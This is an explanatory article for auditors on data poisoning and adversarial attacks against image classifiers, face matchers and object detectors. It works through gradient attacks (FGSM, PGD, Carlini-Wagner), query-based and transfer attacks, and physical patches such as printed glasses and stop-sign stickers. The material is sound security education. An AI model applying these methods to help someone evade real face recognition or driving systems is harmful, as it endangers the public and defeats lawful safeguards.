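# Data Poisoning and Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers, and How to Audit for Them

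## How image classifiers are trained, measured and attacked

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Developers collect pictures that people have already labelled, then run a procedure called training, which automatically adjusts the program until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Police forces, border agencies and other public bodies use closely related programs to find objects in camera footage and to match faces.

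An attacker can make an image classifier fail in two main ways. An evasion attack alters the images the classifier receives, without changing the classifier itself. Data poisoning alters the training data so that the trained classifier makes errors that suit the attacker. The study of both is called adversarial machine learning. Anyone auditing a classifier for these attacks needs to know how it turns pixels into a label, what its accuracy figure measures, and at which stages of its development an outsider could interfere.

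### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that researchers often use to test ideas, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, so a computer stores it as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a classifier does arithmetic on those numbers to predict the picture's class.

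The simplest version is the linear classifier. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, work through one with a toy picture of four pixels, valued 56, 231, 24 and 2. To get a score for "cat", the program multiplies each pixel by a number called a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

(0.2 × 56) − (0.5 × 231) + (0.1 × 24) + (2.0 × 2) + 1.1 = −96.8

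A different set of weights gives "dog" a score of 437.9, the highest of the three classes in the example, so the classifier labels the image "dog". For CIFAR-10, the same method needs 10 × 3,072 weights and ten constants. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which stack many such layers with simple non-linear steps in between and can have tens of millions of weights. In the example, raising the fourth pixel by one raises the cat score by 2.0. In larger classifiers, small changes across thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in score. Adversarial perturbations, small changes an attacker makes to an image to cause a wrong label, depend on this effect.

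Raw scores are awkward to compare, so most classifiers turn them into probabilities with softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In another of the lecture's examples, a picture of a cat gets a score of 3.2 for "cat", and 5.1 and −1.7 for the two other classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which give probabilities of 0.13 for "cat", the correct class, and 0.87 and 0.00 for the other two.

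### Training as lowering a loss

The usual measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, here −ln 0.13 = 2.04. A classifier that put all its probability on the correct class would have a loss of zero, and one that spread it evenly over ten classes would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over the labelled examples.

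It might seem more natural to reduce the number of mistakes directly. The trouble, as MIT's *Object Recognition*, a textbook chapter, explains, is that the count of mistakes is not differentiable. Nudge one weight slightly and the count usually stays where it was, which gives no hint about which way to go. The cross-entropy loss changes smoothly, so it has a gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. In the cat example the loss falls at a rate of about 0.87 for each unit by which the cat score rises. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

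new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient for that weight)

The program repeats this many times over the training set. An algorithm called backpropagation makes the computation practical by applying the chain rule of calculus through the network's layers. Grinnell College's *Readings* lists backpropagation among the five key ideas of the subject.

During training, a developer uses calculus to work out how to adjust the weights to lower the loss. With the weights fixed, the same calculus shows how the loss changes as each pixel changes. An attacker with access to this gradient can use it to alter the pixels so that the loss rises.

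### What an accuracy figure covers

A classifier could label every training image correctly by memorising them, so developers measure performance on images they kept out of training. Li and colleagues recommend a three-way split: a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing settings such as the step size, and a test set that developers use only once, at the end. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

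Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. Its estimated accuracy is 95%, but another 1,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different number. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.0069. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, a margin of about 1.35 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many images. Estimates for subgroups are less precise because they rely on fewer images. With 95 correct out of 100, the margin is about 4.3 points.

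The interval holds only for images drawn the same way as the test set. If all 1,000 came from one car park in daylight, it doesn't cover the car park at night. It doesn't cover an attacker's images either, because an attacker picks them for their effect rather than at random. A classifier can also score well by using a shortcut, such as recognising grass when every horse in a collection stands on it. MIT gives this sort of shortcut as a reason that good classification results can mislead. Clean accuracy will not expose the problem, because test images from the same collection have the same grass in them.

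A single percentage also doesn't show which mistakes the classifier makes. Developers often tabulate them in a confusion matrix, with the true classes down the side and the predicted ones along the top. In the textbook's toy example, the classifier labels 80% of cat pictures correctly, 15% as dogs and 5% as cars. Whether mistaking cats for dogs matters more than mistaking them for cars depends on how someone will use the predictions.

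### Thresholds, object detectors and face matchers

Many public uses of image classifiers require a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a bag contains a weapon or whether a traveler is the person pictured in a passport. A false positive is a yes when the correct answer is no, and a false negative is a no when the correct answer is yes. The classifier produces a score, and an operator or vendor sets a decision threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Almost any system can reach a low rate of one error by accepting enough of the other, so a buyer learns very little from one rate quoted without the other, or without the threshold.

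An object detector locates objects as well as classifying them. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. Evaluators typically count a box as correct when the area it shares with the true box is more than half the total area the two cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If footage contains 80 cars and the detector draws 50 boxes for cars, 40 of them correct, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%.

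Face matching works differently again, because most of the people it has to recognise were not in its training data. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how developers train a neural network on pairs of photographs, adjusting its weights to raise a similarity score when both show the same person and lower it when they do not. In use, the system declares a match when the score passes a cutoff. It can compare a face with one other, as at a passport gate (verification), or with a whole gallery, such as a police force's collection of mug shots (identification).

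False matches become more likely as the gallery grows. If two different people have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cutoff, the system is excellent for a passport gate. But a search of a million strangers will produce one false match on average, and if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. For such searches, the *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses two error rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return somebody, and the false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that miss them. NIST also separates identification, which uses a threshold above zero, from investigation, where the threshold is zero and the system gives a person its best candidates,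 however weak they are. Police searches are often investigations in this sense. By March 2026 the Federation had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken face match.

Detectors and face matchers inherit the weaknesses of image classifiers because they use the same parts. Many detectors propose candidate boxes and then run a classifier on each. A face matcher is a neural network with a gradient, and its developers often train it on photographs from the web that nobody has checked one by one. But Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2 E2025), that detectors are harder to evade than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat several boxes at different scales.

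### Where an attacker can enter

Building an image classifier takes several steps, from the first photograph to the working system, and different organisations often handle them. The table lists the steps in order, with the taxonomy's name for the power an attacker would need at each.

| Stage | What an attacker could do | Term in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Publish or submit images that the developer will gather | Training data control |
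| Labelling | Attach wrong labels, as a contractor or through an open tagging system | Training data control, without a "label limit" |
| Training | Alter the training code or a library it uses | Source code control |
| Model supply | Alter the weights of a model that others download or buy | Model control |
| Use | Change the images that reach the model, or query it to learn how it responds | Testing data control; query access |

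Two of these names are easy to misread. "Testing data" here means any images the finished model receives, not the developer's test set. A "label limit" restricts the attacker, who can add images to the training set but can't choose their labels.

The number of these routes open to an attacker depends on how an organisation gets its model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, distinguishes three arrangements. An organisation may train a model from scratch on outside data. It may download a model that somebody else trained and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller dataset of its own, so both the download and the data are risks. Or it may hand the whole job to a contractor and check only the accuracy of the finished model. That check is weak at detecting a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen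 pattern is in the image, because the model can behave normally on every image the organisation tests.

Data collection is probably the hardest stage to secure. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that the volume and variety of modern training sets make it impractical to inspect every sample. Cinà and colleagues describe extremists who exploited this by uploading pictures of wheeled ovens with an antisemitic tag to corrupt Google's image search. In *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, divides the life of a system into ten stages. It marks poisoning as a threat at eight of them, including after launch, and evasion only at the last, when the system is running.

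### Threat models

We can't judge whether a classifier is secure without specifying the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can access and how much they can change.

The NIST taxonomy sorts attackers' goals into three groups. An availability breakdown makes the system useless to everyone, for instance through poisoning that ruins its overall accuracy. An integrity violation makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. A privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data, which is a separate subject. Cinà and colleagues divide integrity goals further, and an audit needs these finer distinctions. An attacker may target one particular image or any image, and may want one particular wrong label or any wrong label. Getting a photograph of one man labelled as a specific other man is a much narrower aim than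 getting it labelled as anybody else, and an auditor learns little about one by testing for the other.

Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. These may be scores, which show whether a small change helped, or just the final label, which reveals less. Gray-box access falls between the two, as when an attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. White-box access is unrealistic for many systems, but testers assume it because they want the worst case and because secrecy protects a model less than one might hope. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier,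 according to the taxonomy. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that with full access, and try the result on the real one.

The last element is the budget. For evasion, it is the largest change to an image that the threat model allows, written ε. For poisoning, it is usually a share of the training set. A complete threat model for evasion might specify that the attacker wants a picture of a knife to receive any other label, cannot see the weights, may submit 1,000 images and read the top label each time, and may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One for poisoning might let the attacker add 500 images, labeled by someone else, to a training set of 50,000. Loosening any of these terms may make a passing classifier fail, so a robustness figure is nearly meaningless without its threat model.

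### Attack or accident

Evasion happens after training and leaves the model unchanged, while poisoning happens before or during training and its effects stay in the model until somebody removes them. Backdoors are the only attacks in the taxonomy that need control of both the training data and the images the model is given after training.

Honest error is harder to separate from either. Suppose a careless annotator labels 500 dogs as cats in one copy of CIFAR-10, and a saboteur puts the same wrong label on the same 500 dogs in another. The two sets of files are identical, so the same training run on each produces the same weights, the same clean accuracy and the same mistakes about dogs. No test of the data or the model can show which copy came from the saboteur. Only intent separates them, and the official definitions reflect this. Vassilev and colleagues define integrity and availability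 attacks as "deliberate interference" and leave ordinary flaws, such as inaccuracy, outside their scope. ENISA lists human error separately from label tampering, but the weakness it names behind label tampering, the use of unreliable sources to label data, also lets in careless errors.

Real cases are usually less clear than this one. Careless annotators tend to mislabel blurry or ambiguous pictures, while a saboteur has reason to put errors where they do the most damage, so a cluster of wrong labels on clear pictures is grounds for suspicion. It is not proof, because an annotator who misread the instructions would also produce a cluster. Evasion can be just as hard to distinguish from accident. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial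 ones. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images, which can also happen by accident.

The cause makes no difference to a person whose face the system mismatches, so auditors should look for the damage whatever its cause. To establish that there was an attack, they need evidence from outside the model about who supplied each image and label, when, and who could have changed them afterwards.

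## Adversarial perturbations

An attacker who can compute a classifier's gradient can treat the search for an adversarial perturbation as a maximisation problem. For an image x whose correct label is y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy loss that the developer minimized in training, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Every pixel value in the altered image must also stay within the valid range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in this form, which covers most earlier and later attacks.

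The attacker wants a wrong label but optimizes the loss because it has a useful gradient, which is also why developers use it in training. In a targeted attack, which aims for a specific wrong label t, the attacker lowers L(x + δ, t) instead.

### Norms and budgets

The formula doesn't specify how to measure the size of a change. Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1, then choose a norm, a rule that turns the list of pixel changes into one number.

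The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it is usually 4/255. The l2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) used an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 alongside the l-infinity budget of 8/255. A third measure, l0, counts how many pixels differ.

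These budgets allow quite different attacks. With an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can move one value by about 128 levels and leave the rest unchanged, or move all 3,072 by about 2.3 levels each. Moving every value by 8 levels gives an l2 size of 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. A classifier can therefore do well under one norm and badly under another.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) states that no distance measure perfectly captures how similar two images look to people. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can change thousands of values by large amounts, and nobody would notice. There is still an upper limit to sensible perturbation budgets. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into a plain grey square.

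Below that limit, ε is largely a convention, but changing it can change how defences rank. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared published defences at budgets other than the standard one. On CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm, 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking.

### Why small changes add up

Take a linear classifier that separates cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 pictures with a single score, where a higher score means "cat". It has 3,072 weights, each either +0.01 or −0.01. To make a cat look like a dog, the attacker lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight and raises every one that has a negative weight, each by 8/255. All the changes push the score the same way, so it falls by:

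3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Now suppose that a coin flip decides the direction of each change. The sizes are the same, but most of the pushes cancel, and the typical shift is:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

If the classifier initially gives "cat" a 70% probability, the attacker's change lowers that to 47% and flips the label. The random change moves it by less than half a percentage point. Random noise would need to be 55 times as strong to have the same effect, which would mean changing each value by about 443 levels when the largest possible change is 255. So a classifier that handles grainy footage well may still have no resistance to an attack.

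Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n pixel values and an average weight of size m, an aligned change moves the score by ε × m × n, while random noise moves it by only about ε × m × √n. The attacker's advantage is a factor of √n, or 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. They also tested noise as a defence. A network trained on digits with random noise added still mislabelled at least 86% of their adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without it.

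### Gradient attacks

A neural network has no single list of weights to read the directions from, but its gradient supplies a local substitute. Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this idea. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and uses backpropagation to find how the loss changes with each pixel value. The attack keeps only the sign of each of those numbers and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

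x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of L at x)

The attack clips any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. The whole attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst possible change within the l-infinity budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget was large, a quarter of the full pixel range, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white.

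FGSM has an obvious weakness. It measures the gradient once, at the original image, and a neural network's gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures the gradient again at each:

next image = Π(current image + α × sign(gradient of L at the current image))

α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which maps the result to the nearest image within the budget. Under the l-infinity norm, the projection limits each pixel's total change to at most ε. For example, a pixel might start at 100, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108 because the projection undoes any further rise. If the gradient then reverses, the pixel goes back down to 106. FGSM would have moved the pixel straight to 108 in a single step. PGD usually begins from a random point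 within the budget, and a careful attacker runs it several times from different points and keeps the result that is worst for the classifier.

Earlier researchers had taken repeated gradient steps, but Mądry and colleagues argued for making projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test. They attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at widely separated images with nearly the same loss. From these experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that gradient steps might miss rarer and worse perturbations.

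The extra steps matter most against a protected network. Mądry and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, which means training it on attacked images. The network labelled 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, but FGSM cut that to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. An unprotected network can lose nearly all its accuracy. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one with 100 steps of PGD. Its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 66.5% when each value could change by one level, to 3.7% at three levels, and to 0.7% at eight. PGD remains the usual benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

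### Finding the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and do as much damage as they can. A minimum-distance attack turns the problem round: it fixes the wrong label and looks for the smallest change that produces it. Carlini and Wagner's version is the best known. They define a function f that is zero when the target label has the highest score, and otherwise equals the gap by which the target trails the leader. The attacker then minimises:

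‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ)

The constant c sets the balance between the two aims. If it is too small, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find a good c, trying 20 values and running up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. A change of variables keeps every pixel value in the valid range. Saving an image rounds its pixel values to whole numbers, which can stop a perturbation this small from working, so the attack rounds the values at the end and repairs any damage by adjusting individual values.

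Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the objective function f. The best version found changes about a third the size of those found by the worst, the cross-entropy loss, which earlier researchers had mostly used.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, with random target labels, the attack succeeded on every image. The average l2 change was 0.33. A separate l-infinity version needed an average change of 0.013, or about 3.3 levels, and an l0 version changed an average of 13 of the 1,024 pixels. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could make a well-known network mislabel a photograph by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a difference of one level. No attack took more than a few minutes per image on 2016 hardware.

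Minimum-distance attacks have become more useful to testers since then. A tester who knows the smallest successful change for each image can calculate the share of images that survive at any budget without running a new attack for each budget. Scionis and colleagues combine a pool of such attacks for this reason. The measured distances can be larger than the true minimum but never smaller. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.33, a better attack might need only 0.2.

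### Attacks without the weights

All these methods need the gradient, which an outsider attacking a police force's face matcher or a commercial detector will not normally have. An attacker can get around this in three ways, which differ mostly in how many queries to the target system they require.

The first is transfer, in which the attacker prepares the image using a substitute model. It often works because perturbations made for one network tend to fool others. An attacker who already has similar training data can prepare the image without querying the system, so the operator's logs contain nothing unusual before the attack. An attacker without such data can send the system a batch of pictures and train the substitute on its outputs. This takes one query per picture, but the attacker only has to do it once and can then use the substitute to attack any number of images.

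The success of a transfer attack depends on the substitute network. Against the hardened CIFAR-10 network, PGD images made on an independently trained copy, hardened in the same way, cut accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%. Images made on a copy trained only on ordinary pictures cut it only to 86.0%. An auditor who sees little damage from one poorly matched substitute therefore has little evidence that the classifier is robust. Perturbations made on neural networks also transfer to older classifiers with hand-designed features, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026).

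The second way uses scores. An attacker who can read the classifier's probabilities could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and watching the output. For a CIFAR-10 picture, each gradient takes 3,073 queries, so a 20-step attack would need more than 61,000. For a 224 by 224 photograph, one gradient takes more than 150,000. The effect of each change is also hard to detect. In the linear example above, moving one value by 8 levels shifts the score by 0.0003, which is too small to see if the system rounds its probabilities to two decimal places.

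Practical score-based attacks avoid this by changing many pixels together. Square Attack, which Habibi and colleagues used to test their own defence, recolours a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the correct label's score falls relative to the others, and repeats, without ever estimating a gradient. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing, runs it with up to 5,000 queries per image.

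The third way uses only the labels the system returns. The attacker starts with an image that already has the desired label, such as a photograph of a dog when the aim is to have a cat labelled "dog". The attacker blends it with the cat photograph and, by halving the interval eight times, locates the point where the label flips to within 1/256 of the distance between the two images. The attacker then tries small random changes around that point, uses the resulting labels to estimate which way the boundary slopes, and moves along it towards the original cat. Each query returns very little information, so early attacks of this kind needed many thousands of queries per image. NIST puts the figure for recent black-box methods at fewer than 1,000. Limiting queries still helps against these attacks, but not against attacks transferred from a substitute model the attacker built elsewhere.

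### The linear explanation

A network that labels 95% of new photographs correctly can still fail when each pixel moves by a few levels. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to linearity. Developers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, so small aligned changes add up much as they do in the cat and dog example. The success of FGSM, which takes a single step in a straight line, supports this explanation. When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target label's score also rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

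The account could also explain transfer. If networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a change aligned with one should be roughly aligned with the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by running a simple linear classifier on images that had fooled a deep network. When both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions and bend only at the borders between them, so one can compute where a straight line crosses a border. If the linear explanation held strictly, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They did not, and the network was more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This probably rules out the strict version of the explanation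 but not a looser one, since a function with many small bends can still rise steadily.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust, which also weakens the looser version. Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that people can't see.

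### The geometric explanation

A second group of explanations attributes adversarial examples to the high number of dimensions in image data. A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For some mathematical distributions of points in high-dimensional spaces, any boundary between classes must pass close to most of the points, so no classifier can be robust. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this can't fully explain adversarial examples in real photographs, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections.

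In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked for an explanation in the network rather than in the photographs. They started with pictures of pure noise and adjusted each one until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% sure that it showed a particular class, such as a cat. The resulting pictures spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class spread across roughly 20 at most. If the region of pictures that the network confidently labels "cat" extends in almost every direction, a picture of anything else is likely to be near it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust.

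There are two reasons for caution. First, in the paper's simplified mathematical model, a random point is still an l2 distance of about 7 from such a region, far beyond a budget of 0.5, so the model shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Second, the measurement may be partly circular. A fragile network needs only a slight change to classify noise as a cat, so the adjusted images stay almost as scattered as the noise they came from, and that alone gives a high dimension.

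### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations exploit real information in images. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates after an attacker makes the worst change allowed. Ordinary training selects only for usefulness, so a network will rely as readily on a faint texture that predicts "cat" as on ears and whiskers. An attacker can then alter the texture so that it predicts a different label, while leaving the ears and whiskers intact.

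To test this in their main experiment, they chose another class for each CIFAR-10 training image and used PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5 to perturb the image so that a standard network classified it as that class. They then gave the image the new label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled as cats. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

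The new network labelled 63.3% of the test images correctly when the new classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. This suggests that the perturbations contain useful information and are not meaningless quirks. In a harsher version, every class received the label of the next one along, so anything the network learned from visible shapes would lead it to the wrong answer. It scored 43.7%. Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

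This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because the experiment could easily have failed. The fragile-features explanation also accounts for transfer, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

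Not every perturbation works this way. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises another objection, that the fragile features help networks trained on labels but are of little use in other kinds of training. If so, they are shortcuts specific to that training method rather than general properties of images.

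Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind of perturbation is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether the copies also reacted to a perturbation made for the original. If the copies hardly reacted, they counted the perturbation as exploiting a quirk of one network. Such perturbations made up about 64% of successful attacks at a budget of one level, about 40% at three levels, and 0.2% at the usual eight. They acknowledge that the cut-off between the two kinds is somewhat arbitrary, but the share falls steeply as the budget grows. At the standard budget, PGD nearly always finds weaknesses that a similarly trained substitute would share.

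Fragile features can cause errors even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* identifies unaltered test images that ordinary networks misclassify and robust networks classify correctly, and traces the errors to such features.

Adversarial vulnerability may come partly from how networks store concepts. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions to store them in, which is called superposition, so the concepts have to overlap. Suppose that raising one concept by 1 unit raises an unrelated one by 0.1. An attacker who raises 50 such concepts by 1 unit each then raises the unrelated one by 5. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in artificial settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They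 Are Superposition* (2025) adds experiments on a real image network and concludes that superposition is at least one cause. Neither paper shows that it is the main cause. Superposition is also compatible with the fragile features explanation, because a network has to store fragile features too.

### Vision-language models

Many newer systems have no fixed set of classes. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, converts an image and a piece of text into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To use it as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and the system assigns the image to the class whose caption matches it best.

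CLIP's different training has not removed the weakness. Salvatore and colleagues ran their noise experiment on CLIP with 224 by 224 images. A real photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat". Starting from noise, they produced images that scored at least 0.6 against their chosen captions and spread across more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions. The result was the same for captions made of random letters. The experiment measures how easily meaningless images can match a caption, not CLIP's accuracy under a fixed perturbation budget. To measure that accuracy, a buyer would still need to attack the specific model with the captions it will use.

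## Adversarial stickers, patches and patterns in the physical world

The attacks described so far assume that an attacker can edit the pixel values a classifier receives. Somebody who wants to fool a roadside camera usually can't do this. RAND, an American research institute, thinks it unlikely that an adversary could inject noise directly into a remote sensor. The attacker can still change the object in front of the camera, for example by putting stickers on a road sign.

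In a physical attack, the pattern can be plainly visible, with colours as far from the original as a printer allows. But the attacker controls only the surface of the object, and can't know in advance how far away the camera will be, at what angle, or in what light. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and cameras add blur, noise and compression, so printing and photographing the pattern would erase most of a change of 8 levels per pixel value.

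Many physical attacks therefore use an adversarial patch, a strong pattern confined to one region and limited by its area instead of by ε. In the linear cat-and-dog example, moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels shifted the score by 0.96. A patch covering 5% of the picture contains about 154 values. If the pixels there start out mid-grey, the attacker can move each value by half the full range, which shifts the score by 154 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.77. This is nearly as large as the shift from the faint change to the whole picture, and the patch is much more likely to still work when photographed.

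### Optimising over many views

A perturbation tuned to a single photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. The standard answer is a method called expectation over transformation, in which the attacker simulates many views and looks for one pattern that does well on average:

maximise the average of L(g(x, p), y) over simulated views g

As before, x is the scene, p is the pattern, y is the correct label and L is the loss. Each g adds the pattern to the object and then simulates one set of viewing conditions, for example by shrinking, tilting or darkening the image. The attacker follows the gradient of the average loss across views instead of the gradient for any one view.

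Suppose one change to the pattern raises the loss by 5 when the camera faces the object, but lowers it by 4 and by 3 from two other angles. Another change raises the loss by 1 from all three. An attacker who simulates only the frontal view picks the first change. An attacker who simulates all three views picks the second, because it raises the average loss by 1, while the first lowers it by 0.67.

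Labsix, a student research group at MIT, introduced the method and used it on Google's InceptionV3 classifier. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to flat images 96% of the time and to three-dimensional objects 84% of the time, according to Best Practice AI's *Labsix researchers generate images and objects which deceive Google's image classifier*. The objects included a model turtle that the classifier labelled "rifle".

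How well an attack works depends on how closely the simulation matches the physical world. Rotation and distance are fairly easy to simulate, while coloured light is harder. Researchers now simulate whole bodies as well as flat surfaces. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, a 2026 conference paper, describes clothing designed on three-dimensional models that cover every viewing direction.

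Simulation also appeals to testers because physical experiments are slow and nobody can photograph exactly the same scene twice. For this reason, *PADetBench* (2024) compares 20 physical attacks on 48 object detectors in simulated scenes, where the weather and camera angle can stay fixed while only the attack changes. A good score in simulation still needs to be checked outdoors.

### Glasses and stop signs

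In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on spectacle frames and wore them in front of face recognition systems. The frames covered about 6.5% of the image. The researchers had white-box access and optimised each pattern over several photographs of the wearer so that it would tolerate small changes in pose.

Three of the researchers tried the glasses on face-recognition systems trained to recognize 10 and 143 people. When the aim was only to avoid recognition, the glasses worked in at least 80% of each wearer's images. Impersonating a chosen person was less reliable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of his images, but an attempt to pass as the actor Clive Owen worked in only 16%.

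The conditions favoured the attackers, who worked indoors in steady light. The systems also had to choose from a short list of people, whereas a police search compares a face with a large gallery and can return no match. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), who tested disguises on live face recognition, found that attacks using digital perturbations work well but do not capture the complexity of real-life recognition.

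In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a road-sign classifier would label it "Speed Limit 45". To a driver, it still looked like a stop sign with stickers on it. The classifier gave the wrong label for all the images taken in the laboratory and for 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

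This was good evidence that a physical pattern could keep working as distance and angle changed, but weaker evidence that it would fool a car, because the researchers cropped each frame to the sign before passing it to the classifier. A car has to find the sign first, and altered stop signs of this kind did not fool two standard object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Later attacks accounted for this detection step and fooled detectors, at least the ones researchers used to design the attacks.

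### Tests on commercial cars

Car makers don't publish the software that reads road signs, so an attacker has to design a pattern on a public detector and hope that it transfers to the car's system. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. It is harder to establish how often such attacks work on cars in general.

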